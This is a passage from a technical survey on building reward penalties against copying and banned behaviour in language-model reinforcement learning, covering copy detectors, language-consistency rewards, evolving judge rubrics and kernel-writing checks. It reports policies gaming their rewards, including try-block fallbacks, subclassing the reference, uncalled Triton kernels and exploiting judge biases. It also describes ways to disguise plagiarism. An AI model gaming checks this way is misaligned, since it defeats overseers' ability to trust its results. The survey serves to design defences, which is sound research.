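where p(P) is the probability that the model gives the text on its own, and p(P | S) is the probability it gives the text after reading the source. Suppose the text contains an unusual claim that has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the source and 1 in 10 with it. The claim then adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the gain. A stock phrase that is equally probable in both cases adds nothing.

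The researchers tested whether the gain came from reuse by gradually replacing the relevant parts of the source with unrelated news text. The gain on plagiarized passages fell as they replaced more of the source, while the gain on new passages stayed near zero.

However, a shared topic also makes text easier to predict. In 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, BM25 flagged 71 percent and the average gain flagged 63 percent. A classifier that used the whole distribution of gains flagged only two pairs, or 0.125 percent. Nobody had checked whether these articles copied from each other, as news reports sometimes do, so some of the flags may have been correct. The classifier's low rate is also hard to judge without its recall, because a classifier that never flags anything would have a rate of zero.

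These were static tests, and a policy might reduce the gain by choosing words to which the scoring model assigns low probability. The measure also has the same problem with summaries as an embedding check. An honest summary is easier to predict when its source is given, so penalizing the gain would discourage the policy from using the source at all.

### Checking for translated copies

One way to detect a translated copy is to translate the output into the source's language and apply an ordinary check. Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection service for schools and universities, added such a check in 2012. According to Campus Technology's *Turnitin Adds Translated Plagiarism Detection* (2012), the check translated students' assignments into English and compared them with more than 17 billion web pages and 200 million student papers.

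When a policy translates an English source into Spanish and the check translates it back, the wording can change at each step, because a translator often has several good options for a word or sentence structure. The earlier example, "The old bridge closed in March because the river had weakened its piers", might come back with "pillars" in place of "piers" and its other 12 words unchanged. A freer translation could come back as "In March the ageing bridge shut, its supports eroded by the current", which shares no three-word sequence with the original.

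How well this approach works therefore depends on the quality and style of the translation. *Plagiarism detection across languages* (Abdelaal et al., 2025) cites a 2014 system for English and Arabic that translated the text and then applied winnowing, the fingerprinting method that stores selected character sequences. The system reached 81 percent recall and 97 percent precision. *A Systematic Review of Multilingual Plagiarism Detection* warns that translation errors make the later comparison less reliable, and that plagiarists can also paraphrase in the new language.

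A policy can also translate its own text into another language and back, though the best detectors in the 2014 competition caught most back-translated passages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) gives indirect evidence of how much of a text survives this process. It studies Bloomz, a model that had memorized a set of test translations. The researchers translated the test sentences into another language and back before giving them to Bloomz. The model often still reproduced much of the memorized translation, with BLEU scores of 20 to 60 out of 100, but it reproduced very little when back-translation had changed a sentence too much. The quality of translation between the two languages thus affects how well back-translation disguises a text, but a poor translation may also lower the policy's task reward.

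The other way to detect translated copies is to use a multilingual embedding model, which gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The check then works as it does for paraphrases, without a translation step. In *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (2025), models had to pick the true translation of a sentence from a set that included near-misses with a different meaning. One widely used model, multilingual-e5-large, chose correctly 88 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the test.

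Results are worse when the model has to search a collection, and they vary greatly by language. *Improving Semantic Proximity in Information Retrieval through Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) tested a smaller version of the same model on collections with documents in English and one other language. The table gives a score out of 100 for how completely the first ten results covered the relevant documents, before and after extra training to align the languages.

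| Languages in the collection | Query language | Original model | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | English | 54 | 65 |
| English and German | German | 39 | 62 |
| English and Greek | English | 24 | 62 |
| English and Greek | Greek | 8 | 53 |

The extra training removed most of the gap between German and Greek, so the gap came largely from the original model's training and not from anything inherent in Greek. Models can show a similar weakness on specialized text. In *ChemCLIR-Bench* (2026), a test with chemical patents, one model typically ranked the matching text in another language about five times lower than the match in the query's own language.

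If translations have lower cosine similarities than paraphrases, a threshold set on English examples will miss many translated copies. Lowering the threshold for every language would flag more English text that isn't a copy. A policy could also learn to use whichever language the embedding model handles worst, if the task reward accepts answers in that language.

Recent tests on English and Arabic are inconclusive. Abdelaal and colleagues built a system that translates foreign texts into Arabic and then compares their embeddings, and they report an F₁ of 0.91. But that score comes from a collection of Arabic documents, so it is weak evidence about translated plagiarism. *Translating or Stealing?* (2026) tested three methods on an Arabic version of an English short story, with 60 percent direct translation, 30 percent paraphrase and 10 percent original writing. Their overall accuracy was only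 23 to 26 percent. If accuracy reflects those proportions, labelling everything as direct translation would have scored 60 percent. However, the study used a single story and tested no modern multilingual embedding model, and one of its methods, Rabin-Karp, searches for exact strings and can't match text across languages.

When a check finds a match between texts in two languages, it may not be clear which came first. *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction* (2024) addresses this by comparing how probable each text is as a translation of the other. On whole documents, the method identified the original 80.5 percent of the time for human translations and 95.5 percent for machine translations. In a plagiarism dispute over 86 matching passages, it indicated that the English text came from the German one. A reward designer rarely needs this test, because the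 source exists before the policy writes anything.

### Rewards for staying in one language

A designer can avoid translated copies by requiring the policy to answer in a given language. Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, already use a similar requirement. They want users to be able to follow the reasoning, but the models often switch to English or mix languages.

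*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained without a language-consistency reward mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding the reward kept the model's language consistent, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in programming. Nothing in the first run's reward discouraged mixing languages, so the mixing was not an evasion, but it shows that a policy can drift into other languages without a penalty pushing it there.

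Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, use a stricter rule for their M-Thinker models. A language detector checks the reasoning and the answer separately. The output receives −1, even if the answer is correct, unless the detector finds only the question's language in both. By this measure, nearly 100 percent of the trained models' outputs were consistent. The reasoning and the answer can be in different languages, so *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also measures them separately. It finds that even answers are not always in the question's language. Gemma 3 12B mostly answered in that language, while Phi-4-mini did so for English and Chinese but not for several others.

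A detector that gives one verdict for a long text leaves room for evasion. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, found that policies learned to include just enough of the required language to satisfy such a detector. They replaced it with a check on each step:

1. Split the reasoning at line breaks and remove the mathematical notation.
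2. Identify the language of each remaining line.
3. Divide the number of lines in the required language by the number that contain any ordinary language.

A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if this share reached the current threshold. The threshold rose in steps from 10 to 95 percent, each time after 90 percent of the correct, properly formatted outputs had reached the previous level. The gradual increase let the policy transfer its reasoning skills from English without a sudden loss of accuracy.

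The table compares rewards for Qwen3-4B-Base on competition problems, averaged over French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. In the last column, a response must have a correct answer and at least 90 percent of its steps in the right language.

| Training reward | Correct | Steps in the right language | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| Bonus for the whole text's language | 27% | 93% | 20% |
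| M-Thinker's strict rule, reproduced | 35% | 86% | 23% |
| Bonus for the share of steps | 33% | 98% | 32% |

The French results for M-Thinker show the problem most clearly. The model answered 36.5 percent of the questions correctly, but only 10.1 percent correctly and with at least 90 percent of the steps in French. With the step-by-step bonus, those figures were 36.0 and 35.1 percent. The comparison favours the step-by-step method, because Wang and colleagues trained and tested it with the same measure, while M-Thinker had trained on a different one. The measure also ignores lines that contain only mathematics, so a policy could in principle pass by writing fewer words and more formulas.

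A language requirement is most useful for preventing copying when paired with a copy check that works well in one language. It would stop a policy from evading an English copy check by answering in Greek, but not from translating the source text into Greek and back into English.

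## Language-model judges and growing lists of penalties

Overlap and embedding checks compare an output with a source text, but many rules don't involve a source. For example, a developer might not want a counselling model to explain how an exercise works when nobody asked, or a storytelling model to end a conflict by having the villain suddenly change sides. Neither fault has a particular wording, but a language-model judge can apply such rules because it can assess what a passage does.

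### How a verdict becomes a deduction

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical design. The judge receives the user's prompt, the response and a rubric, which is a numbered list of criteria. In a single call, it returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for each criterion. The reward is

R = ( Σ wₖ·gₖ over wanted properties + Σ |wₖ|·(1 − gₖ) over unwanted ones ) / Σ |wₖ|

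where gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion k holds, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric has two wanted properties with weights of 3 and 2, and "copies sentences from the source" with a weight of −5. A response with both wanted properties earns 1 if the judge finds no copying and 0.5 if it does.

This prompt requires an explanation but no quotation from the response. A stricter prompt could require a quotation, which a program could then check against the response. Explanations also seem to make verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that consistency fell when judges had to answer without explaining first. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), on imitation of an author's style under EU copyright law, gives the judge legal definitions, splits the question into smaller ones and requires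 a justification for each verdict.

The compute needed for judging depends on how many questions each call covers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) uses one call per output to check all its rules, or about 100,000 calls for 200 training steps with 512 outputs each. Comparing outputs in pairs takes far more compute. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan et al., 2026) uses eight outputs per prompt, which make 28 pairs. With all 13 criteria in use, each prompt requires 364 comparisons, or about 46 per output.

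### Inconsistent verdicts

The same judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority for that pair. A reworded prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so pairs with a clearer winner would probably produce fewer reversals.

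Stronger judges are also inconsistent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave mixed verdicts on 10 of 50 items over ten runs, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. A narrow written rule may help. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 decide whether agents that left a review incomplete had admitted it, omitted it or claimed to have finished. A single verdict matched the majority of eight verdicts 97.7 percent of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had omitted the gap or claimed to have finished.

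Developers can reduce this noise by combining several verdicts. Yagubyan needed an average of 11 verdicts for their majority to match the 50-verdict majority with 95 percent probability. But a majority vote can weaken a text penalty. Suppose a judge flags a certain kind of disguised copy in one call out of ten, at random. A large enough deduction would still deter the policy from copying. If the developer takes the majority of 11 calls, the chance of a flag falls to about 3 in 10,000, so the copying almost always goes unpenalized. A deduction proportional to the share of calls that flag the output avoids this problem, because its average is the same as with a single call.

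A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its score 97.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.3 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, but Llama's scores agreed less with human ratings than Qwen's did.

### Persuasion by style and misread rules

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known weaknesses to see what a policy would do with them. They trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on health questions. One judge scored each output against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format.

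In six of eight runs, the policy learned to add the feature while its rubric score fell or levelled off. This began between steps 68 and 478, and earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. The policy that learned to praise itself on health questions scored 36.1 on a medical test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. In the other two runs, the policy never exploited the bonus, which the researchers attribute to the feature's rarity in those tasks. Because the researchers chose the size of the bonus, these runs don't show how strong such preferences are in ordinary judges.

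Mahmoud and colleagues studied judges' natural errors by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the judges' verdicts. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

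The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause:

- In 36 percent, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts.
- In 35 percent, the judge credited something the response had left unsaid.
- In 29 percent, the judge accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim.

In a text penalty, the same tendencies could cause both misses and false alarms. If a rule requires quotation marks and a named source for any borrowed sentence, a judge that accepts partial compliance will pass a copied sentence that has quotation marks but no named source. A judge may also flag an honest summary as copying if it accepts a related idea as a match.

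Better judges only partly solved the problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answers on 86 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78 percent when they didn't. The trained answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9 percent went to correctness or to things the answer should avoid. A developer can add rules about what to avoid, but has to know in advance which faults the policy will develop.

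### Writing penalties while the policy trains

Baldo and colleagues use a language model as a judge to find those faults during training. Their method, Dynalize, takes an output's score from a reward model trained on human preferences and subtracts 0.5 for each active penalty that the judge finds applies.

The list changes as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large model called the proposer receives 32 recent outputs, two from each of 16 groups. Labels show which ones the reward model scored above their group's average.
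2. The proposer looks for flaws in the higher-scored outputs and writes each as a rule that a judge can check on a single output. It must find examples in at least two groups.
3. A second pass compares each candidate with the list and discards it if an existing penalty already covers the behaviour. The method doesn't merge penalties.
4. At most one new penalty joins the list per round.
5. A smaller model judges every output. A penalty leaves the list after a step in which no output triggers it.

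The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. For counselling, the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. The table compares Dynalize with training on the reward model alone. The counselling benchmark runs from 1 to 6 and the story benchmark from 0 to 100. "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward-model score |
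|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score fell. By the end, about 60 percent of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" also spread until a penalty explicitly covered it.

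Dynalize's largest gain in counselling was on a scale for natural, unformulaic language, which is close to what the penalties target. It also led by 0.19 to 0.35 points on the other four scales, so the benefit went beyond the listed habits. The language model that proposed penalties also scored the benchmarks. Two other language models rated the same counselling conversations and gave Dynalize leads at least as large, but none of these ratings came from people.

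### Whether the list converges

The counselling run produced 20 penalties and the story run produced 15. Some covered surface habits, such as asides between dashes. Others required understanding the purpose of a passage, such as the penalty for telling patients they had reached an insight before they had said so themselves. The story penalties covered faults such as garbled text, needless epilogues and opponents who change their minds after a short speech.

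The list grew because penalties rarely came off it. Uncommon habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, but common ones, such as asking several questions at once, persisted at low rates. If a habit appears in 2 percent of replies, the chance that 512 independent replies all lack it is about 1 in 30,000. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of replies would also keep a penalty on the list in more than 99 percent of steps, even if the habit had vanished. A long list of penalties therefore does not prove that the policy keeps finding new ways to evade them.

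The rate of new penalties is more informative. In the story run, 11 were added in the first 100 steps and 4 in the second 100, which suggests that the proposer was running out of new patterns. In the counselling run, 11 and then 9 were added, which shows little sign of convergence.

Five of the counselling penalties were also similar, each targeting unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works. They were added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The policy may have moved to forms of explanation that the earlier rules didn't cover, or the check for duplicates may have been too lenient. If the check was too lenient, one explanation could lead to several deductions. The published results don't distinguish between these possibilities, but a run with the list frozen at step 100 would show whether the later penalties helped.

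Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the behaviour can change form. Baldo and colleagues used the outputs that triggered penalties to build 15,000 new training pairs for the counselling reward model, which they added to the original set of about 30,000. A policy trained on the new reward model alone still improved and then declined on the benchmark. When they ran Dynalize with the new model, the proposer found 15 penalties, most of them different from the first set. The original list had mostly targeted padding, while the new one included a rule against one-word replies such as "Night."

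The penalties reduced known faults and delayed the decline in quality, but they didn't make the reward safe to optimize indefinitely. On held-out counselling prompts, replies triggered fewer than two of the discovered penalties on average with Dynalize, compared with more than four without it. This comparison covers only faults that had already been listed. Both Dynalize runs ended slightly below their best benchmark scores.

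### Shorter and changing lists

Other developers limit the list's length. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent with criteria that a language model wrote during training. One of their examples is a rule against copying retrieved text word for word, which a policy might do to make its citations look accurate. They kept a fixed number of criteria, choosing those whose scores varied most between outputs. They dropped any that gave every output the same score, since those give GRPO no training signal. *AMARIS* (2026), which also revises criteria during training, instructs its model to keep the set as small as possible.

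But removing a penalty also removes the deterrent. In Baldo and colleagues' story run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later removed, and had to be restored at step 45. The only downsides of keeping an inactive penalty are the extra text the judge must process and the risk of false alarms.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that a policy can't easily earn the reward with a fixed template. Motwani and colleagues tested a version of this idea on stories. Compared with a fixed rubric, it raised the win rate against the original model from 57.5 to 65.7 percent on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1 to 55.4 percent on another.

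### Stray tokens in stories

Motwani and colleagues wanted to improve a model using its own judgments, since judging a story may be easier for it than writing a good one. A frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs, at first on one criterion, such as plot coherence. Every 100 training steps, they add a new criterion and give it half the total weight. They chose this interval because training on a single criterion improved overall quality for only about 100 steps. Quality then declined even as the score on that criterion kept rising.

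For comparison, a fixed rubric gave each story an absolute score on all criteria at once. Its reward rose almost to the maximum during training, but the stories did not consistently improve. Some contained non-English tokens. In one, stray characters replaced the length of time a reporter had covered small-town oddities.

| Qwen3-4B | Repetition score (lower is better) | Win rate against the original model |
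|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.51 | – |
| Fixed rubric | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | 7.52 | 73.9% |

The win rates come from GPT-5.2, which still preferred the fixed-rubric model's stories to the original model's more than half the time. So a strong judge can favour stories that are more repetitive and occasionally garbled. Human readers preferred the curriculum-trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5 percent of the time, which is better evidence of real improvement, but this test didn't include the fixed-rubric model.

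The form of the question also affects a judge's verdict. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the curriculum-trained stories in 59 percent of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average rubric score than the originals, 40.0 compared with 40.8. A judge may overlook a defect that no criterion mentions. Baldo and colleagues' proposer detected garbled text with non-English characters by step 15 of the story run, and the judge had a specific rule against it from then on.

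### Experts and judges on reused ideas

Language-model judges seem well suited to enforcing a rule against reusing a source's ideas. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested for such reuse in research written by language models. They asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the sources of 50 documents, of which 36 were new proposals and 14 were examples presented in earlier studies.

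The experts scored each document from 1 for original work to 5 for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the suspected sources to check the high scores. Twelve documents, or 24 percent, kept a 4 or 5. The share rises to 36 percent if cases where those researchers couldn't be reached are included. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that corresponded to an earlier paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The two names share no words, but a reader can see the match by comparing their roles in the two methods.

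Turnitin found none of the sources of the 12 confirmed cases, and OpenScholar, a search system for scientific papers, found one. The system that wrote the proposals also used a model to search for similar papers and compare them with each proposal, but this filter removed only about 1 percent of the proposals.

For a larger test, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. The table shows how many the judges identified as plagiarized.

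| What the judge had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search tool | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

In tests on 36 disguised papers, Turnitin and OpenScholar detected none. The main difficulty was finding the source, since the judges usually recognized the reuse once they had it. A reward function with the source in the prompt matches the easiest condition for detection.

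However, every proposal in this test was plagiarized, so 89 percent is a recall figure. A judge that always answered "plagiarized" would score 100 percent, and the small models that Guo and colleagues tested gave that answer almost every time. Gupta and Pruthi also expect the test to be easier than real cases, because each proposal came from a single paper that GPT-4o was instructed to plagiarize.

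Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that telling experts to presume plagiarism may have inflated the scores in their expert study. In four cases, the source's authors lowered a score by at least two points. The experts also chose which three of five proposals to assess, which may have biased the sample. But they had limited time and may have missed sources. The study didn't put human-written proposals through the same search, so it can't show that models reuse ideas more often than people do. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that unattributed reuse is built into how models generate text, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

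The instructions affected what people noticed. In an earlier study, experts who weren't told to suspect copying rated model-written proposals as more novel than human ones. In a pilot test for *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a language-model judge treated a citation as a sign that the work was unoriginal, and giving it a search tool didn't fix the problem. If a reward used such a judge to penalize reuse, a policy could raise its score by keeping the borrowed idea and deleting the citation.

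## Banned calls in code: string, structure and execution checks

A developer who wants to ban copying or certain function calls in code can do more than search for strings. Software can parse the program, trace which parts use which others, or run the program and record what happens. These checks can establish much of what a program does, whereas a judge can only estimate what a passage of prose does.

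### How plagiarism detectors compare programs

A student who copies a programming assignment can rename every variable and change the layout without affecting how the program runs. The detectors that universities commonly use ignore such changes. Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, describe the approach behind MOSS (which also uses winnowing), JPlag and Dolos:

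1. The detector parses each program and converts its main elements into tokens such as "variable", "assign" and "loop start". It discards names, data types, values and layout.
2. It looks for runs of tokens that two programs share. JPlag tries to cover one program with runs taken from the other, as *Evaluating the robustness of source code plagiarism detection tools* (2021) explains.
3. It ignores runs below a minimum length, because unrelated programs share many short ones.
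4. The share of tokens inside the remaining matches becomes the similarity score, and a teacher inspects the pairs with the highest scores.

A few structural changes can break up the matches between a program and its copy. *Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short program that calculates square roots in a loop. The copy replaces a "for" loop with a "while" loop and moves an addition into the print statement, but still prints the same numbers.

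| Program | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Original | method start, variable, loop start, variable, assign, variable, apply, assign, apply, loop end, method end |
| Copy | method start, variable, variable, loop start, variable, apply, apply, assign, assign, loop end, method end |

Each program has 11 tokens, but the longest run they share is three tokens ("variable, loop start, variable"). A detector with a minimum match length of four would report 0 percent similarity.

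### Automated disguises for copied code

Making such changes by hand can take a beginner longer than doing the assignment, but software now makes them automatically. The simplest method inserts dead code, statements that don't affect the result. Sağlam and Schmid disguised solutions to six student assignments this way and measured the median similarity between the copies and their originals.

| Assignments | JPlag alone | Dead code removed | Dead code removed and matches joined |
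|---|---|---|---|
| Four in Java | 5–20% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Two in C++ | 19% | 39–43% | 74–75% |

In one Java assignment, JPlag alone gave the copies a slightly lower median similarity score than pairs of unrelated programs. The first defence in the table works out which statements depend on each other, deletes those that nothing depends on and puts the rest in a standard order. The second joins neighbouring matches across small gaps. Together, the two defences raised the median similarity of unrelated programs by at most 7 points, so they probably add few false alarms.

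For the C++ programs, Sağlam and Schmid used a tool that inserts statements until the similarity score falls below a threshold. The tool adapts its output to a detector, somewhat as a policy does in training. With JPlag alone, the C++ copies scored just under 20 percent, which is consistent with a tool that stops once it gets below the threshold. With the defences in place, this kind of tool has to insert many more statements, and the length of the resulting programs reveals the manipulation.

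Refactoring, or restructuring a program without changing what it does, is harder to undo than dead code. Maisch and colleagues built Nocte, which rewrites every program into a standard form before JPlag compares them. For example, it turns all "for" loops into "while" loops and removes variables that are read only once. With Nocte, the median similarity for refactored copies was 76 to 92 points higher than for unrelated programs. Joining matches gave a gap of only 23 to 39 points, and removing dead code did not help.

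However, the test used only kinds of refactoring that Nocte has a rule for. Like a table of lookalike letters, Nocte undoes only the changes its developers anticipated, but there are countless ways to rearrange a condition in a program.

Maisch and colleagues also had GPT-4 disguise programs. They tried nearly 50 prompts and found that general requests, such as asking for code that looks different but behaves the same, changed the structure more than specific instructions did. They kept 16 prompts for the main test. GPT-4 disguised programs less reliably than the automatic tools did, and plain JPlag still gave many of the copies higher similarity scores than unrelated programs. But none of the defences clearly separated the copies from the unrelated programs, and Nocte barely improved on plain JPlag.

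GPT-4 had no access to the detector's scores, and nothing ensured that its rewritten programs still worked. A policy trained with feedback on both detection and correctness might disguise code better.

### String bans in *Kevin*

Researchers have observed policies evading code checks while training models to write kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Many of these training runs use or adapt KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model has to replace the operations in a PyTorch reference program with faster kernels. The first level has 100 tasks with a single operation each, such as a convolution. The second has 100 tasks, each with a sequence of operations that a good programmer would fuse, or combine into one kernel, to avoid storing intermediate results.

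The task reward in these runs depends on whether the new program's outputs match the reference's on random inputs, and usually also on the new program's speed. A program that calls PyTorch's own operations passes the output check and runs about as fast as the reference, but it contains no new kernel, so the developers need a separate rule against such calls.

Besides copying the reference, the models in *Kevin* found two other ways to use it. Some wrapped a broken kernel in a "try" block, so that the program fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. Others defined their program as a subclass of the reference, so it inherited the working code without repeating it.

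GRPO reinforces these tricks strongly when a model can't yet write correct kernels. A correct program in *Kevin* scores 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the reference that runs at the same speed scores 1.3. If the other 15 outputs in a group of 16 fail and score 0, the copy's advantage is about +3.9. Lowering the copy's score wouldn't help unless it fell to 0, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which gives a single positive reward among 15 zeros the same advantage whatever its size.

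Besides banning "torch.nn", as described earlier, the developers gave a reward of 0 to programs containing "try" or "except", to stop the fallbacks, and to programs containing "pass", to stop the subclasses. The subclasses used "pass", a Python statement that does nothing, to fill an otherwise empty definition. But a ban alone can't teach a weak model to write kernels. If the only correct-looking output in a group now scores 0 like the rest, the model learns nothing from that group. The developers also switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, which could solve some tasks without these workarounds.

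If the check applied these bans literally, it would reject many honest programs:

- The prompt allows some uses of "torch.nn", such as storing a model's parameters, and the honest kernel that the paper presents as its main example contains the string several times. The working check presumably made exceptions for these uses.
- The reference for that example has the comment "Forward pass of the model." A program that kept the comment would contain the banned word "pass", even if the check matched only whole words.
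- Some programmers use "try" and "except" to handle real errors, with no hidden fallback.

A policy can learn to avoid these strings with little effect on its kernels, which rarely need them. The more serious problem is that the ban misses equivalent code. In PyTorch, "torch.matmul" and the "@" operator both perform matrix multiplication, and neither contains "torch.nn". A subclass can also inherit the reference without using "pass", because Python accepts a docstring in its place. *Kevin* doesn't measure how often its final model used such alternatives.

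### A required marker in AutoTriton

The developers of AutoTriton (2025), a model that writes kernels in the Python-based language Triton, required a string instead of banning one. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward was 0 for any program without "@triton.jit", the marker that programmers put above each Triton kernel. A program can pass this check by defining a kernel it never calls. Liu and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the released model's programs for single operations were hacks, including some of this kind.

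*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem by comparing a loose test with a strict one. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and a task counted as solved if at least one passed. The loose test checked only that the program compiled and gave correct outputs. The strict test also required Triton kernels to do the actual computation.

| Model | Single operations, loose | Single operations, strict | Fused operations, loose | Fused operations, strict |
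|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without kernel training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 | 73% | 63% | 65% | 14% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87% | 81% | 81% | 15% |

AutoTriton's reward can't fully explain its drop from 94 to 1 percent on fused operations. Qwen3-8B, which had no kernel training, fell from 56 to 0 percent, and much larger general models also lost most of their successes. Even TritonRL's model, whose training included the strict test, fell from 77 to 23 percent. Models seem to leave part of a fused task to PyTorch whether or not they learned to do so from a reward.

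AutoTriton's starting model, Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, wrote at least one program that met the strict rules, correct or not, on 49 percent of fused tasks. AutoTriton did so on 11 percent, so its training made it worse at following the rules on these tasks. But on single operations, the same training raised correctness under the strict rules from 19 to 57 percent, so the model did learn to write real kernels.

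AutoTriton was trained with supervised learning on example programs and with reinforcement learning, and either stage could have taught it to leave work to PyTorch. KernelLLM, which was trained only on examples, met the strict rules on just 3 percent of fused tasks. Its training data, KernelBook, includes a convolution example in which PyTorch does the convolution and the Triton kernel only adds a constant to each channel. A model can therefore learn this habit by imitation, before any reinforcement learning.

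### TritonRL's linter and judge

Woo and colleagues used the strict test as a gate during training. A program earned a positive reward only if it passed all of the following:

1. A linter, which is a program that inspects code without running it, looks for at least one kernel with the "@triton.jit" marker.
2. The linter checks that the program calls its kernels and flags any reliance on PyTorch's ready-made operations.
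3. A language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, decides whether the program is cheating.
4. The program compiles and matches the reference on five random inputs.

The judge can reject a program that passes a linter. In one of the paper's examples, a kernel is supposed to normalize its input, but it squares the numbers, ignores the squares and writes back the original input. The program calls a Triton kernel, but the kernel doesn't normalize anything. The judge's instructions forbid kernels that only copy their input or that skip a required step, such as calculating an average.

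Two of the judge's five rules concern quality rather than honesty. One requires the kernel to address a known performance bottleneck, and the other to use the processor's parallelism well. An honest but slow kernel could break either rule, so the strict scores may understate how often models wrote real kernels.

TritonRL's model also had an advantage in the comparison because Woo and colleagues trained and evaluated it with the same kind of test. Its small drop on single operations, from 81 to 78 percent, could mean that it rarely cheats or that it learned to cheat in ways the test misses.

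The published results also don't isolate what the gate contributed. Before reinforcement learning, Woo and colleagues trained two versions on programs written by stronger models. The share of fused tasks with at least one program that met the strict rules changed as follows:

| Source of the examples | Qwen3-8B at the start | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
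| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38% | 88% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Reinforcement learning also raised strict correctness on these tasks from 13 to 23 percent in both versions. No run used the loose test as its reward, so it is unknown how much the strict test helped.

### Recording which kernels run

Liu and colleagues compared training with and without a check. They criticize TritonRL's judge as imprecise and prefer evidence from running the program. Their check modifies Triton's kernel launcher to record each kernel that runs. If no Triton kernel runs, the check marks the program as incorrect, and the program gets no reward.

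The paper's execution check runs each program in both PyTorch's training mode and its evaluation mode, because a program can behave differently in each. One hacked program defined a kernel it never called. It also skipped the real calculation in training mode, the default, and so appeared very fast.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice from the same starting point, once with the check and once without, and applied the check when evaluating both. They measured the share of programs for fused tasks that were correct and at least as fast as the reference. This share kept improving through long training with the check, but stopped improving after about 50 steps without it. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of finished models, because the two runs differed only in the check.

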